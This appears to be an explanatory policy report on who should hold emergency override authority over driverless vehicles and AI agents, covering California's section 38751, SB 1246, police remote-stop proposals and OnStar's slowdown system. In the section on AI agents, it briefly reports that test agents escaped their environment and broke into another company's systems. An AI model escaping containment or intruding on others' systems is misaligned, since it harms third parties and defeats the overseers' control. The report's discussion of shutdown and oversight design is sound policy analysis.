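# Who should hold emergency override authority over consumer autonomous vehicles and AI agents

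## What an emergency override is and who could hold it

An emergency override is an outside instruction that replaces what a driverless vehicle or an AI agent would otherwise do. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user through tools, accounts or websites. Examples of overrides include a firefighter asking for an empty robotaxi to be moved away from a hydrant and a government telling a company to withdraw an AI model. Override authority is the legal right to decide that an override will happen, and override capability is the technical means of carrying it out. Different people often hold the two. The firefighter may have the right to clear the hydrant but no way to move the car, while the company that can move it may not know there is a fire.

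In a hypothetical case, a fire breaks out in an apartment building halfway down a narrow street. Three robotaxis are nearby. One is standing empty beside the hydrant, one is carrying a passenger toward the building, and one is about to turn onto the street. A resident's own self-driving car is pulling out of a garage with the resident in the back seat. Another resident, away at work, has told a shopping agent to restock the kitchen, and the agent has just booked a courier to bring groceries to the building. The fire captain could wave and shout at human drivers or bang on their windows, but these cars may have nobody at the wheel, and the software that sent the courier isn't on the street.

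Robotaxis getting in the way of first responders is now a familiar problem. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, identified a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the vehicles' makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). The same month, San Francisco's responders complained of blocked emergency routes, and a city supervisor called for fines (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*).

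### Five kinds of override

The captain could want any of five things, and they fall very differently on the people involved.

The simplest override is to stop one machine. The robotaxi halts, and its passenger stays inside, perhaps in smoke, until the doors open. Even this requires some knowledge from responders. A 2025 white paper by police chiefs, Virginia Tech researchers and the US Justice Department drew on a survey of 378 police and first responders. According to a summary by the department's community-policing office (COPS Office, 2025), responders must be able to recognise a driverless vehicle, know how to signal it to stop, and be sure that it will stay still. Stopping the shopping agent freezes its task at whatever point it has reached, and the resident may already have paid for the groceries.

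A geofence order directs vehicles to leave or avoid a defined area. It does not target particular cars, so the captain does not need to know that a third robotaxi is waiting around the corner. If the three robotaxis belong to two companies, though, the captain needs to reach both. A California statute, reproduced by FindLaw, gives emergency officials (police officers, firefighters, paramedics, dispatchers) a power of this kind. Such an order burdens anyone whose destination is inside the area, including a resident whose own car will not drive home. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a block on an address, a website or a service.

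Rerouting lets a trip continue on a different route. RAND's *The Police Could Be Controlling Your Self-Driving Car* (2016), a commentary by Martin Libicki, listed sending cars around closed lanes and police, fire and ambulance activity among the first uses that public authorities would find for overrides. The passenger loses a few minutes. A similar override of an AI agent might make it send a courier to a neighbour's door.

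Taking over control is different because someone outside the car then drives it and chooses where the person inside goes. Libicki imagined police using this power to end high-speed chases and pull over drunk drivers. Someone who takes over an AI agent works inside the user's accounts and may well be able to see their messages and payment card.

Last, an authority or a company can disable an entire fleet or model. This affects people who have nothing to do with the fire, such as a rider across town on the way to a hospital. Perez (2026) recounts the clearest example so far in *The Law of Stop*, a law article on halting AI systems. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1.

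These five kinds of override can't be ranked from mild to severe. A geofence order affects many people slightly, while taking over control affects one person about as severely as an override can. A law that grants "override power" without specifying the kind leaves largely undefined what the holder may do.

### The roles inside a "kill switch"

The phrase "kill switch", which appears in the title of a bill in Congress on AI shutdown, suggests one act by one person. The red button beside an escalator is close to that, because anyone may press it and nobody checks first. Even so, people may not press it when they should. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and died ten days later. Everyone present had access to the button and the right to press it, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee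 stopped the escalator.

Perez argues that stopping a machine is a legal and institutional practice, of which a switch is only one part. For vehicles and agents, the practice splits into four roles: deciding to use the override, verifying that the order is genuine, carrying it out, and being able to refuse it on the spot or review it afterwards.

At a street fire, the fire captain decides whether to order an override. The person who answers the phone at the robotaxi company verifies the captain's identity without being able to see a uniform. Verification matters because, as Libicki pointed out, a system that lets authorised people control someone else's car gives hackers a built-in way to do the same. A company employee then passes the instruction to the car, and its software carries it out. The employee may refuse if they doubt the caller, and several companies design their software to reject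 any instruction it classes as unsafe. A regulator or court may later review what happened.

Anthropic's withdrawal involved the same roles, but different parties held them. The Commerce Department made the decision, and Anthropic carried it out while disputing the grounds. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set by statute. According to Perez, the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so any reviewer would have little to examine.

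### Automated driving and the people behind it

An automated driving system is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation by level. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes while a person supervises. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 product, and the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) explains. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over when it asks. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless robotaxi, doesn't need a person as long as it stays within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 car can drive itself without those limits.

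California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. It also leaves trip scheduling and the choice of destination out of the definition of the driving task. The definition therefore separates overrides that change where the vehicle goes while the software keeps driving, such as a geofence order or a reroute, from those that take over the driving.

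The companies' remote staff divide along the same line. A remote assistant advises a vehicle from a distance, a job that AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, defines as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance. Under California's definitions, a remote assistant may give a vehicle new goals or alert it that it needs to stop. An assistant can therefore do most of what a fire captain is likely to ask for, but only a remote driver can take over the driving.

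According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for some 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. This ratio works because nobody watches each car. The car's software sends a question, an assistant answers, and the software uses the answer or discards it. An emergency override starts instead with a person on the street, and the software may not have sent a question at all. A specially certified team in the United States handles Waymo's coordination with emergency responders.

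Whether anyone can remotely take control of a vehicle depends on the company. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that nobody inside or outside the company can remotely steer, brake or accelerate its driverless trucks. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, an operator can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo wrote in its letter that it has a tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a lane on a fast road, but that staff have never used it outside training.

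These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check little of them. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), every company he questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. The companies also said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office replied that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on that.

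### Why stopping is not always safe

When an automated driving system cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which California's rules define as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not specify where the vehicle should stop. According to a California Highway Patrol bulletin, a Level 3 car whose driver fails to respond will slow to a halt in its traffic lane and switch on its hazard lights. That may well be the best outcome available for the people in the car, but on a narrow street the stopped car can block a fire engine behind it.

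Fleets can produce the same effect without anyone ordering it. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that over the Fourth of July in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework. A captain who orders every vehicle on the block to freeze could leave the street in much the same state. Perez notes a similar problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence.

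Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also cause problems. An agent that loses power between paying for an order and recording the payment may pay twice when it restarts. One that halts while moving files may leave them half moved.

### What an AI agent is and where it runs

Perez defines an agentic AI system as one that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. It differs from a chatbot because it has direct access to tools such as a browser, a file system or an outside service. The shopping agent, for example, places a grocery order instead of describing how to place one.

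Such an agent has several parts, which may be in different places. A model works out the next step, and a program around the model carries it out, using the user's logins to act on websites. Other businesses then do what the program requests. When a company hosts the agent, the model and the program both run on servers that the company controls or rents, so the company can end the session. When the program runs on the user's own machine but calls a company's model over the internet, the company can cut off the model but cannot control the program. If the user has downloaded the model as well, no AI company can stop the agent. The user can still shut it down or cut the machine's power, and shops and banks can refuse the logins.

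Shutting down the agent after it has booked the courier does not call the courier back; somebody has to contact the delivery firm. Perez makes the general point that control of agents is divided among many actors, and stopping an activity in one place may leave it running in another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was able to act first, and it stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI traced them to itself four days later.

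### Company fleets and private machines

A robotaxi company has an operations room, a phone line and a live map of its cars, so one message to the company can get all of them moved. A private owner has none of these, and may be asleep in the back seat or away in another city. The owner also has more to lose than a robotaxi rider, because the car is the owner's property and perhaps their only way to leave the area.

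Driverless cars are only now reaching private buyers. In November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy its Cybercab for personal use (Moon, 2026, *Tesla starts taking Cybercab orders for personal use*). The car has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals (Digital Journal, 2026, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*), so neither the owner nor a firefighter who climbs in can drive it away manually. Tensor, a San Jose startup, has shown a Level 4 car for private ownership (KTVU, *San Jose startup unveils first consumer-focused fully autonomous car*).

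One party can also own a car or agent while another operates it. Tesla aims to let customers use their existing cars without a driver in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported that owners would do this by adding their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages. Such a car would belong to a private person but operate within the company's service area. Similarly, a hosted agent acts for the user, with the user's money, on a machine that a company runs.

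### Six answers

There are six proposals for who should hold override authority. Emergency officials could give orders for the company to carry out. Police could control vehicles directly. The company could decide for itself, on the grounds that it knows what its machines can safely do. Owners and users could have the final say over their cars and AI agents. A national authority could issue shutdown orders, which are government instructions to restrict, suspend or stop an AI system. Or a statute could give several of these parties each a defined share of the authority.

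## The case for orders from emergency officials through the company

The fire captain on the narrow street knows things that a robotaxi company can't know from its operations room, such as where the hoses will go and which wall might come down. The company knows where all its cars are, which ones have passengers and whether the car beside the hydrant has room to reverse, none of which the captain can see. Supporters of this first answer therefore want the official to decide that the vehicles must move and the company to work out how.

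When emergency officials give orders through the company, a fire captain doesn't have to learn the controls of every model on the road. Nobody outside the company needs remote access to the vehicles, so hackers don't gain the extra way in that Libicki worried about. And because the company operates under a state permit, it can be held responsible when a car fails to move.

California's legislators accepted much of this reasoning in SB 1246, a 2026 act on driverless vehicles. They wrote in its findings that officials must be able to "reach a qualified human in real time and receive an immediate, meaningful response" (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). The union SEIU, which sponsored the bill, pointed to driverless cars that had driven through active police standoffs and over fire hoses (Assembly Committee on Transportation, *SB 1246*, bill analysis, 2026). People at these scenes could have told the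 company to keep its cars away.

Every order has to pass through an employee who may be slow, busy or confused, so supporters want the law to set deadlines for the company.

### What section 38751 requires

California put such deadlines into section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, which legislators passed in 2024 as part of AB 1777 and which took effect on July 1, 2026. The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, gives powers to any "emergency response official". The term includes dispatchers, first responders and peace officers, who include sheriffs' deputies, Highway Patrol officers and city police. The list is open-ended and sets no minimum rank, so a new dispatcher has the same power as a fire chief. The section defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A burst water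 main would probably qualify, but a long-planned city parade probably would not.

A company must keep a free emergency telephone line open for officials whenever its driverless vehicles are on public roads. An employee with "situational awareness" of all the vehicles must answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also carry a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach an employee within 30 seconds. The captain's crew could therefore deal with the robotaxi at the hydrant by talking to an employee through its device, without first finding out whose car it is and which number to dial.

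However the official gets through, the employee must be able to immobilize the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Section 38751 requires this ability but does not explicitly require the employee to use it whenever an official asks, although the rule would make little sense if employees were free to ignore the request. The word "or" also leaves a company some room to argue that one of the three abilities is enough. The 30-second limit covers only the time until somebody answers, and the section sets no deadline for the car to move.

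If a vehicle has an on-board system that lets someone physically present move it, the company must train police and firefighters to use the system and give them access to it in an emergency. The section does not extend this access to paramedics or dispatchers, and it does not require companies to install such a system. Waymo's cars already have one, but the Assembly Committee on Transportation noted that Zoox, another robotaxi company, builds a car without a steering wheel. If a Zoox is blocking a hydrant, the fire crew may have to rely on the company's staff to move it.

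To issue a geofence order, the official sends the company a message by any commonly available means, identifying the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or another customary description. The official must also state in the message how long the company should keep its vehicles away, based on "a reasonable assessment of the emergency", and can extend that time if necessary. Counsel Stack's text contains no maximum duration and no rule for verifying that the sender is an official.

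Fire departments have to prepare for geofence orders in advance. An official who wants to begin sending them first notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A department that waits until a fire to notify the company could face a six-week delay.

Section 38751 covers only companies whose vehicles operate without a human operator physically present. Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the rules on voice devices and on-board access, but their makers must still run the telephone line and act on geofence orders. How the section applies to privately owned cars is less clear. A company must direct "its fleet", a term the section does not define. A robotaxi company's fleet is easy to identify, but it is debatable whether a manufacturer's fleet includes cars it has sold.

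### Two minutes to send an instruction

Within two minutes of receiving a geofence message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area", but the section sets no time by which the area must be empty. People often describe the geofence power as though it could empty a street in two minutes. An AI-generated summary in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), for example, refers to manufacturers obeying geofence messages within two minutes.

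Suppose that a company takes geofence orders by telephone and the captain calls at noon. The section allows an employee 30 seconds to answer. If the captain then needs 20 seconds to give the address and the duration, the company has until 12:02:50 to send the instruction. The cars don't have to start leaving until then, and a car in a blocked street may take far longer than that to get out.

Legislators arrived at this wording in steps. In the earliest draft that CalMatters collected, the manufacturer would have certified that the vehicle itself could comply with geofencing protocols. A later draft required the company to direct a vehicle in the affected area to leave or avoid it. The final version requires the company to send a direction to its whole fleet, which also covers vehicles about to enter the area.

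It makes sense to regulate when the company sends the instruction rather than when the car clears the street. A fixed deadline for clearing the street might push the company to move a car with a fire engine behind it or a passenger halfway out of the door. But the captain cannot see whether the company has sent the instruction. If a robotaxi is still on the street after five minutes, the company may have missed its deadline, the car may be stuck, or the message may never have arrived. Until July 2028, the company doesn't have to confirm that it received the order.

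### How the state's rules compare

Driverless vehicle companies need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which adopted new rules for them on April 28, 2026. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), overstated the geofence power. It described a zone that driverless vehicles may not enter and "must exit" if already inside, with possible permit restrictions or suspension for violations.

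The California DMV's rules stay close to the statute, and they too require the company to send the direction to its fleet. They define an "avoidance area" as a location that officials identify in a geofencing message and that the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid for as long as the official specifies.

According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the original draft of this definition was inconsistent with section 38751 and added requirements beyond it. The department agreed, rewrote the definition, and brought its definitions of "emergency" and "emergency geofencing message" into line with the statute. Regulators therefore looked closely at the geofence wording and chose to require no more than the legislature had.

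The rules appear to require less than section 38751 on one point. Under the rules, the person who answers the emergency line needs situational awareness of "the autonomous vehicle", whereas the statute refers to all of the vehicles. An employee who can see only one car is of limited use to a captain who wants three moved. A state agency can't normally relax a statute through its own rules, so the broader duty presumably still applies.

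The California DMV's rules on permit applications are tougher about geofence orders than section 38751. Under that section, the DMV may not renew, reinstate or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the duties on telephone lines, voice devices and on-board access, but the company doesn't have to certify that it complies with geofence orders. The DMV's rules add geofence orders to what a company must certify when it applies for a deployment permit or asks to change the permit's terms. A company needs this permit to offer rides or sell vehicles to the public. But the permit has no expiry date, so a company that is content with its existing territory, hours and vehicles could go years without having to certify anything.

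### Slower powers over whole fleets

A captain's geofence order covers one area for the length of an emergency, while the DMV can restrict a company across the state for months. Before 2026, the department's only sanction for a company that broke the rules was to suspend or revoke its permit, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. Regulators may well hesitate to take such a drastic step over a few badly parked cars. One draft of AB 1777 would have given the department milder options. The final bill does not include them, but the department wrote similar ones into its 2026 rules.

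The California DMV can now reduce the number of vehicles a company runs in an area. It can also limit where, at what hours, in what weather and on which types of road the company operates, or require a person in each vehicle. It can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". It defines this as a condition that makes severe injury substantially likely unless the company's operations stop or shrink before an investigation is complete.

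Otherwise the process is deliberately slow. The department normally gives 30 days' written notice before it suspends, revokes or restricts a permit. A company that requests a hearing within ten days of receiving the order is entitled to one before the order takes effect, unless the order is immediate. To have an operational restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem.

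These powers also affect private owners, however "its fleet" is interpreted. When the California DMV suspends a permit, the manufacturer must stop deploying the affected vehicles with the automated feature enabled on public streets, and it must tell their owners why. The DMV also requires manufacturers to tell buyers that they can use the vehicle only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit. An owner could therefore lose the use of a car with no steering wheel because of what other cars of the same make did.

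California imposed a fleet-wide restriction of this kind on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to a November 2026 Fortune article, "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars were still running on city streets a week later.

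A geofence order would have been a poor tool for this problem. Road crews usually plan construction closures, so a closure might not count as a sudden and unexpected occurrence. An order for one closure also would not have covered the next. The freeway ban addressed a fault that could recur anywhere on the network, while leaving in place rides on city streets, which had not caused the problem. But the ban came after the incidents, and a regulator's ban can't help officers standing in the road when a car drives toward them.

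### The fight over SB 1246

Local governments and unions thought section 38751 should also have required companies to send a person to the scene. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) made the cities' case that, without this requirement, local emergency crews could end up dealing with companies' vehicles when they crashed or blocked a road. Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote SB 1246, said the DMV's new rules only confirmed the need for the bill. Supporters also cited a December 2025 blackout in San Francisco that left some emergency staff on hold.

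The bill that reached the Assembly Committee on Transportation in June 2026 would have required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five passenger vehicles. With its whole fleet on the road, Waymo would have needed about 600 assistants instead of 70. The committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to watch and could cope with as many as nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to micromanage. The experiment is weak support for a one-to-five rule, though, because it tested people who monitored vehicles continuously, which Waymo's assistants don't do. How many assistants a city needs depends mainly on how many cars get into trouble at the same time.

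The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association replied that the bill conflicted with duties that were about to take effect. It wanted legislators to see how the 30-second rule worked before adding to it, and argued that companies were already training police and firefighters. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to rigid rules that dictate methods instead of setting performance standards. That objection has some force against a staffing ratio, because a well-staffed company can still answer the phone late. It is much weaker against a limit on how long a car may block a fire engine, because such a limit is a performance standard.

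The transport committee sided with the industry on several points. It called a five-minute limit for moving stalled cars unrealistic in city traffic. It also warned that federal law might supersede state rules on how companies design a manual override, and that courts might reject a requirement for California driver's licenses, which only residents can get. Its amendments removed the staffing ratio and most of the fixed time limits.

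| Subject | Bill before the June amendments | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At least one for every five passenger vehicles | No ratio, but enough staff to respond immediately to all calls |
| Licenses | Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians need a California license and must be in the US | Only remote drivers need a license, valid for driving in California, and must be in the US |
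| Time to clear an obstruction | 5 minutes if the car can drive, 30 minutes if it needs a crew or a tow | No general limit; the DMV will publish guidelines on technicians' arrival times |
| On-board manual override | Required in every driverless commercial vehicle | Not required if remote staff can release, move or switch off the vehicle |
| Largest penalty | $10,000 for obstructing an emergency | Up to $10,000 per vehicle, after a 30-minute grace period |

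A second committee questioned two of the remaining provisions. The bill allowed outside contractors to supply technicians only if they employed at least 50 of them. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) called this threshold "seemingly arbitrary", since a small tow firm nearby might arrive sooner. The bill also required companies to notify local officials of any failure that could affect multiple vehicles, and the committee feared that this would swamp dispatchers with reports of minor incidents. Legislators changed both provisions. A contractor can now qualify by using a tow operator that already works with the Highway Patrol or another public agency, and the notification requirement now covers only failures that affect "a substantial number" of a company's vehicles within a local jurisdiction.

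The Assembly passed the bill 65 to 11, the Senate approved the changes 28 to 7, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. Its provisions take effect on July 1, 2028. GovBuddy's summary, dated October 2, still describes a ratio of one remote worker to three vehicles, but the signed text below it contains no ratio.

### What changes in 2028

The most useful change for the captain may be the small requirement that a company acknowledge a geofence order within two minutes of receiving it. If no acknowledgment arrives by then, the captain will at least know that something has gone wrong. Companies must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they predict in their planning. The act understandably makes an exception for wider telecommunications failures outside a company's control, but a city may also have the most stalled cars during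 those failures.

The act also creates the role of local incident technician, a person the company sends to the scene with authority to move the vehicle by hand or tow it. The company must dispatch one immediately when a crash or stalled car blocks traffic, or when an official or 911 dispatcher asks. The act counts traffic and parking enforcement staff as officials in its new chapter but not in section 38751, so a parking officer will clearly be able to summon a technician but may not be able to issue a geofence order.

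The new fines come from SB 1246. AB 1777 created none, and a company that ignores section 38751 mainly risks its permit. From July 2028, city attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue for up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician or to report a fleetwide failure. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by San Francisco's transportation authority, applies the $5,000 fine to "other violations" in general, but the text that GovBuddy reproduces is narrower and leaves out section 38751. A company will face no fine under either law for taking ten minutes to pass on a geofence order or five minutes to answer the emergency line.

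The $10,000 penalty applies to each commercial vehicle that gets in the way of an emergency for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, not when an official asks the company to move the car or sends a geofence order. If a captain spends 20 minutes on the phone with a remote assistant before requesting a technician, the company has 50 minutes before the penalty applies. Half an hour is a long time in a building fire, so the penalty is better suited to punishing companies that abandon a stalled car than to getting a hydrant cleared in time. The court must also consider how serious the obstruction was and whether the company had done it before.

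### Texas

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), the new regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. A response plan sets out what a company will do when its car meets a fire engine, and a licensing authority can check the plan before any car is on the road. California also requires plans, but section 38751 lets an official make decisions the plan doesn't cover during an emergency. The Texas measures that EMS1 lists would help the captain if the plan covered a narrow street with a robotaxi at the hydrant and two more on the way. If it didn't, the captain would need the power to give orders and a company willing to carry them out.

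## The case for direct police control of vehicles

Under section 38751, an official who wants a moving driverless car to stop must first reach the company. The company has 30 seconds to answer, and in that time a car going 30 mph travels a quarter of a mile. Supporters of direct police control argue that officers have the authority to stop a vehicle and should be able to send the command themselves.

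A short delay is tolerable when a robotaxi is standing empty beside a hydrant, but much more dangerous when someone is using a vehicle as a weapon. In Insurance Journal's *How to Get Autonomous Cars to Pull Over for Police* (2019), Saul Jaeger, a police lieutenant in Mountain View, California, asked what would happen if someone ordered a driverless car, threw in a backpack with a bomb inside and sent the car off alone. Officers who spotted the car would want to stop it before it reached a crowd.

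The same article describes a stop that police had to improvise. In November 2018 a California Highway Patrol officer saw a Tesla doing 70 mph on Route 101 with its driver slumped in his seat. Lights and sirens didn't wake him, and the car kept going, apparently on Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. One patrol car held back the traffic behind while another pulled in front of the Tesla and slowed until both cars had stopped. This worked because the officers happened to know how the software would react to a slowing car. Their training didn't cover it, and they had no way to command the Tesla directly.

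### Deaths in police pursuits

The largest benefit supporters hope for is an end to high-speed chases. *Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023* (Hendrix, Martin and colleagues, 2026) counted 6,352 deaths in 15 years, or about 423 a year. Deaths still rose by 2% a year after adjustment for population and the total number of crashes. The worst year on record was 2022, with 577 deaths, according to Denver7's *Police chase deaths reach record highs in the US, new data shows*.

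The true numbers are probably higher, because the federal database relies on police crash reports. San Francisco Chronicle reporters searched news stories, lawsuits and autopsy records and found at least 660 deaths that official datasets had missed (IRE, *Counting the dead*, 2025).

A third of those who died in police pursuits between 1996 and 2015 were bystanders or people in uninvolved vehicles, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Police Vehicle Pursuits, 2012-2013*. Law Officer's *Police Pursuit Crashes Kill a Virginia Teen and Hospitalize a Pregnant Bystander* (2026) reported that, over the last weekend of November 2026, a pursuit crash in Virginia killed a 16-year-old passenger and another in Sacramento put a pregnant bystander in hospital.

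Police can avoid deaths from car chases by giving up the chase, but then the driver may get away. Connecticut has generally limited pursuits to violent crimes and urgent circumstances since 2019. In 2025, its police ended 80% of pursuits early because of restrictions, according to Police1's *Conn. police terminated 80% of pursuits early due to restrictions in 2025* (2026). A remote stop might let officers catch some of those drivers without a chase.

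The pursuit figures support police control of driverless cars less than they first appear to, because the people who flee from police are driving. Robotaxis don't flee, and Waymo designs its cars to pull over when they detect a police car behind them with its lights flashing. Most of the lives at stake therefore depend on whether police can stop ordinary cars, and a getaway driver can choose an older car as long as those are allowed on the road. Libicki acknowledged in his RAND commentary that an override system would need rules to keep nearly all non-autonomous vehicles off the road and to stop criminals from modifying their cars to ignore commands.

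Police also have a less intrusive option in GPS tagging, which lets officers follow a car's location without chasing it or taking over its controls. In field trials, police using it caught 80% of suspects with no injuries or property damage, according to Hendrix and colleagues. A tag doesn't stop a car that is heading for a crowd, but in an ordinary chase it achieves much of what supporters want from a remote stop.

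### What police and researchers proposed

In September 2014, RAND convened 16 experts for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. The resulting report, *Using Future Internet Technologies to Strengthen Criminal Justice* (Hollywood, Woods and colleagues, 2015), describes a hypothetical case in which an officer directs an empty, badly parked car to a new place and the car automatically notifies its owner. The panel identified 45 needs for technology and policy. Policies for dealing with automated vehicles ranked first for law enforcement, but an interface for officers to take direct control of unmanned vehicles ranked last overall.

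The panelists could have valued the interface and still ranked it last, because they scored each need by its value multiplied by the chance of meeting it, and they counted cost, civil rights and security against that chance. The overall ranking also covered courts and prisons, which have little reason to stop a car. Still, John Hollywood, the lead author, told Slate that the police representatives weren't eager to push for control, according to *Should police be able to take control* (2015).

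Libicki wrote in a commentary a year later that every make of car would need to interpret a command in the same way, and that the system would need a way to address one car without stopping all the cars around it. He also warned that giving every police officer this power would create hundreds of thousands of authorised users.

The idea had risen in priority by July 2019, when the National Institute of Justice sponsored another panel. The institute's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that the panel named 17 top needs, including ways to "securely direct autonomous vehicles or communicate intentions to them". This wording is broad enough to cover a message that a road is closed. Another top need was a way to reach a responsible human during a traffic stop or emergency, and California took that approach in section 38751.

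Of all these proposals, a European police plan comes closest to giving police both the authority and the capability to stop any car. The European Network of Law Enforcement Technology Services (ENLETS), a group of police technology officials from EU countries, adopted a work programme that included remote stopping. It planned a technical standard that could be a "build in standard" for all cars entering the European market, according to Statewatch's *New police cooperation plan includes surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping technology* (2014). Auto Express quoted the group's reasoning that fleeing cars endanger the public and police usually lack an efficient way to stop them safely. ITS International reported that an officer would activate the device from a control-room computer, cutting the car's fuel supply and switching off the ignition.

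An EU committee on internal security endorsed the programme in December 2013 but said no country had to take part or pay for it. The European Commission later agreed to give ENLETS €500,000 for its work in 2015, according to Statewatch's *EU funding for network developing surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping tools*. Press reports had suggested the devices could be in all new cars by the end of the decade, but no EU rule required them by then.

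Public distrust may have been part of the problem. British officials led the ENLETS work on remote stopping. In a 2014 poll of British motorists, 46% worried that police could abuse the power, but 48% would back the technology if they could activate it themselves, for example after a theft (Statewatch, *Police push ahead with remote vehicle stopping technology despite "Big Brother" concerns*). An insurance website ran the poll, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests many drivers objected less to the device than to who would control it.

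Dutch police approached carmakers and worked with them to test whether police could stop cars from Tesla, Audi, Mercedes and Toyota or drive them to chosen places. Hans Schönfeld, the force's chief innovation officer, told The Next Web (2018) that the answer was "yes, we probably can". The carmakers had a reason to cooperate, since criminals could exploit any weakness the police found. PropertyCasualty360 described how police might recover a stolen car by getting the owner's permission and sending the car to the nearest station with the thief locked inside. But MobileSyrup's *Remote access will allow police to drive stolen vehicles* reported that the technology wasn't ready and that Schönfeld expected it to take about ten years, until around 2028.

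### How OnStar slows a stolen car

The nearest working system is much older and doesn't need an automated car. OnStar, General Motors' subscription service for connected cars, demonstrated Stolen Vehicle Slowdown in 2007 and planned to offer it on nearly 1.7 million vehicles from the 2009 model year. It works in five steps:

1. The owner reports the theft to police and then calls OnStar. OnStar checks that the owner hasn't opted out of the slowdown service and confirms with police that they are treating the car as stolen.
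2. An OnStar adviser finds the car by GPS and gives its location to police. The owner doesn't get the location, a rule that GM explains as a safety measure in GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*.
3. Officers catch up with the car and confirm that they can see it. The adviser makes its hazard lights flash, so that the officers know OnStar is connected to the right car.
4. When the officers judge that conditions are suitable, they ask for a slowdown.
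5. The adviser sends the command. The accelerator stops working and the car slows to about 3–5 mph, but the driver can still steer and brake.

This sequence combines the procedure in Automotive Fleet's *New OnStar Capability to Assist in Stolen Vehicle Recovery* (2007) with a more recent promotional account by OnStar. Police confirm the theft, identify the car and choose the moment, but an OnStar employee sends every signal and could refuse. OnStar is therefore an example of officials giving orders through a company. It is good evidence that remote stops can work, but it doesn't show that police need to send the commands themselves.

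The first carjacking stopped by remotely disabling the vehicle was in Visalia, California, in October 2009. A man with a sawn-off shotgun ordered Jose Ruiz and a passenger out of Ruiz's Chevrolet Tahoe. The Los Angeles Times' *OnStar stops truck that was carjacked at gunpoint* (2009) reports that the passenger refused at first, but Ruiz persuaded him to obey because he knew OnStar could disable the truck. When police tried to follow the Tahoe, it sped away, and OnStar cut off its accelerator. The thief fled on foot. Police recovered the truck less than 16 minutes after someone first contacted OnStar, Automotive Fleet reported. That time included finding the truck and getting officers within sight of it, which a police-controlled system would also have to do.

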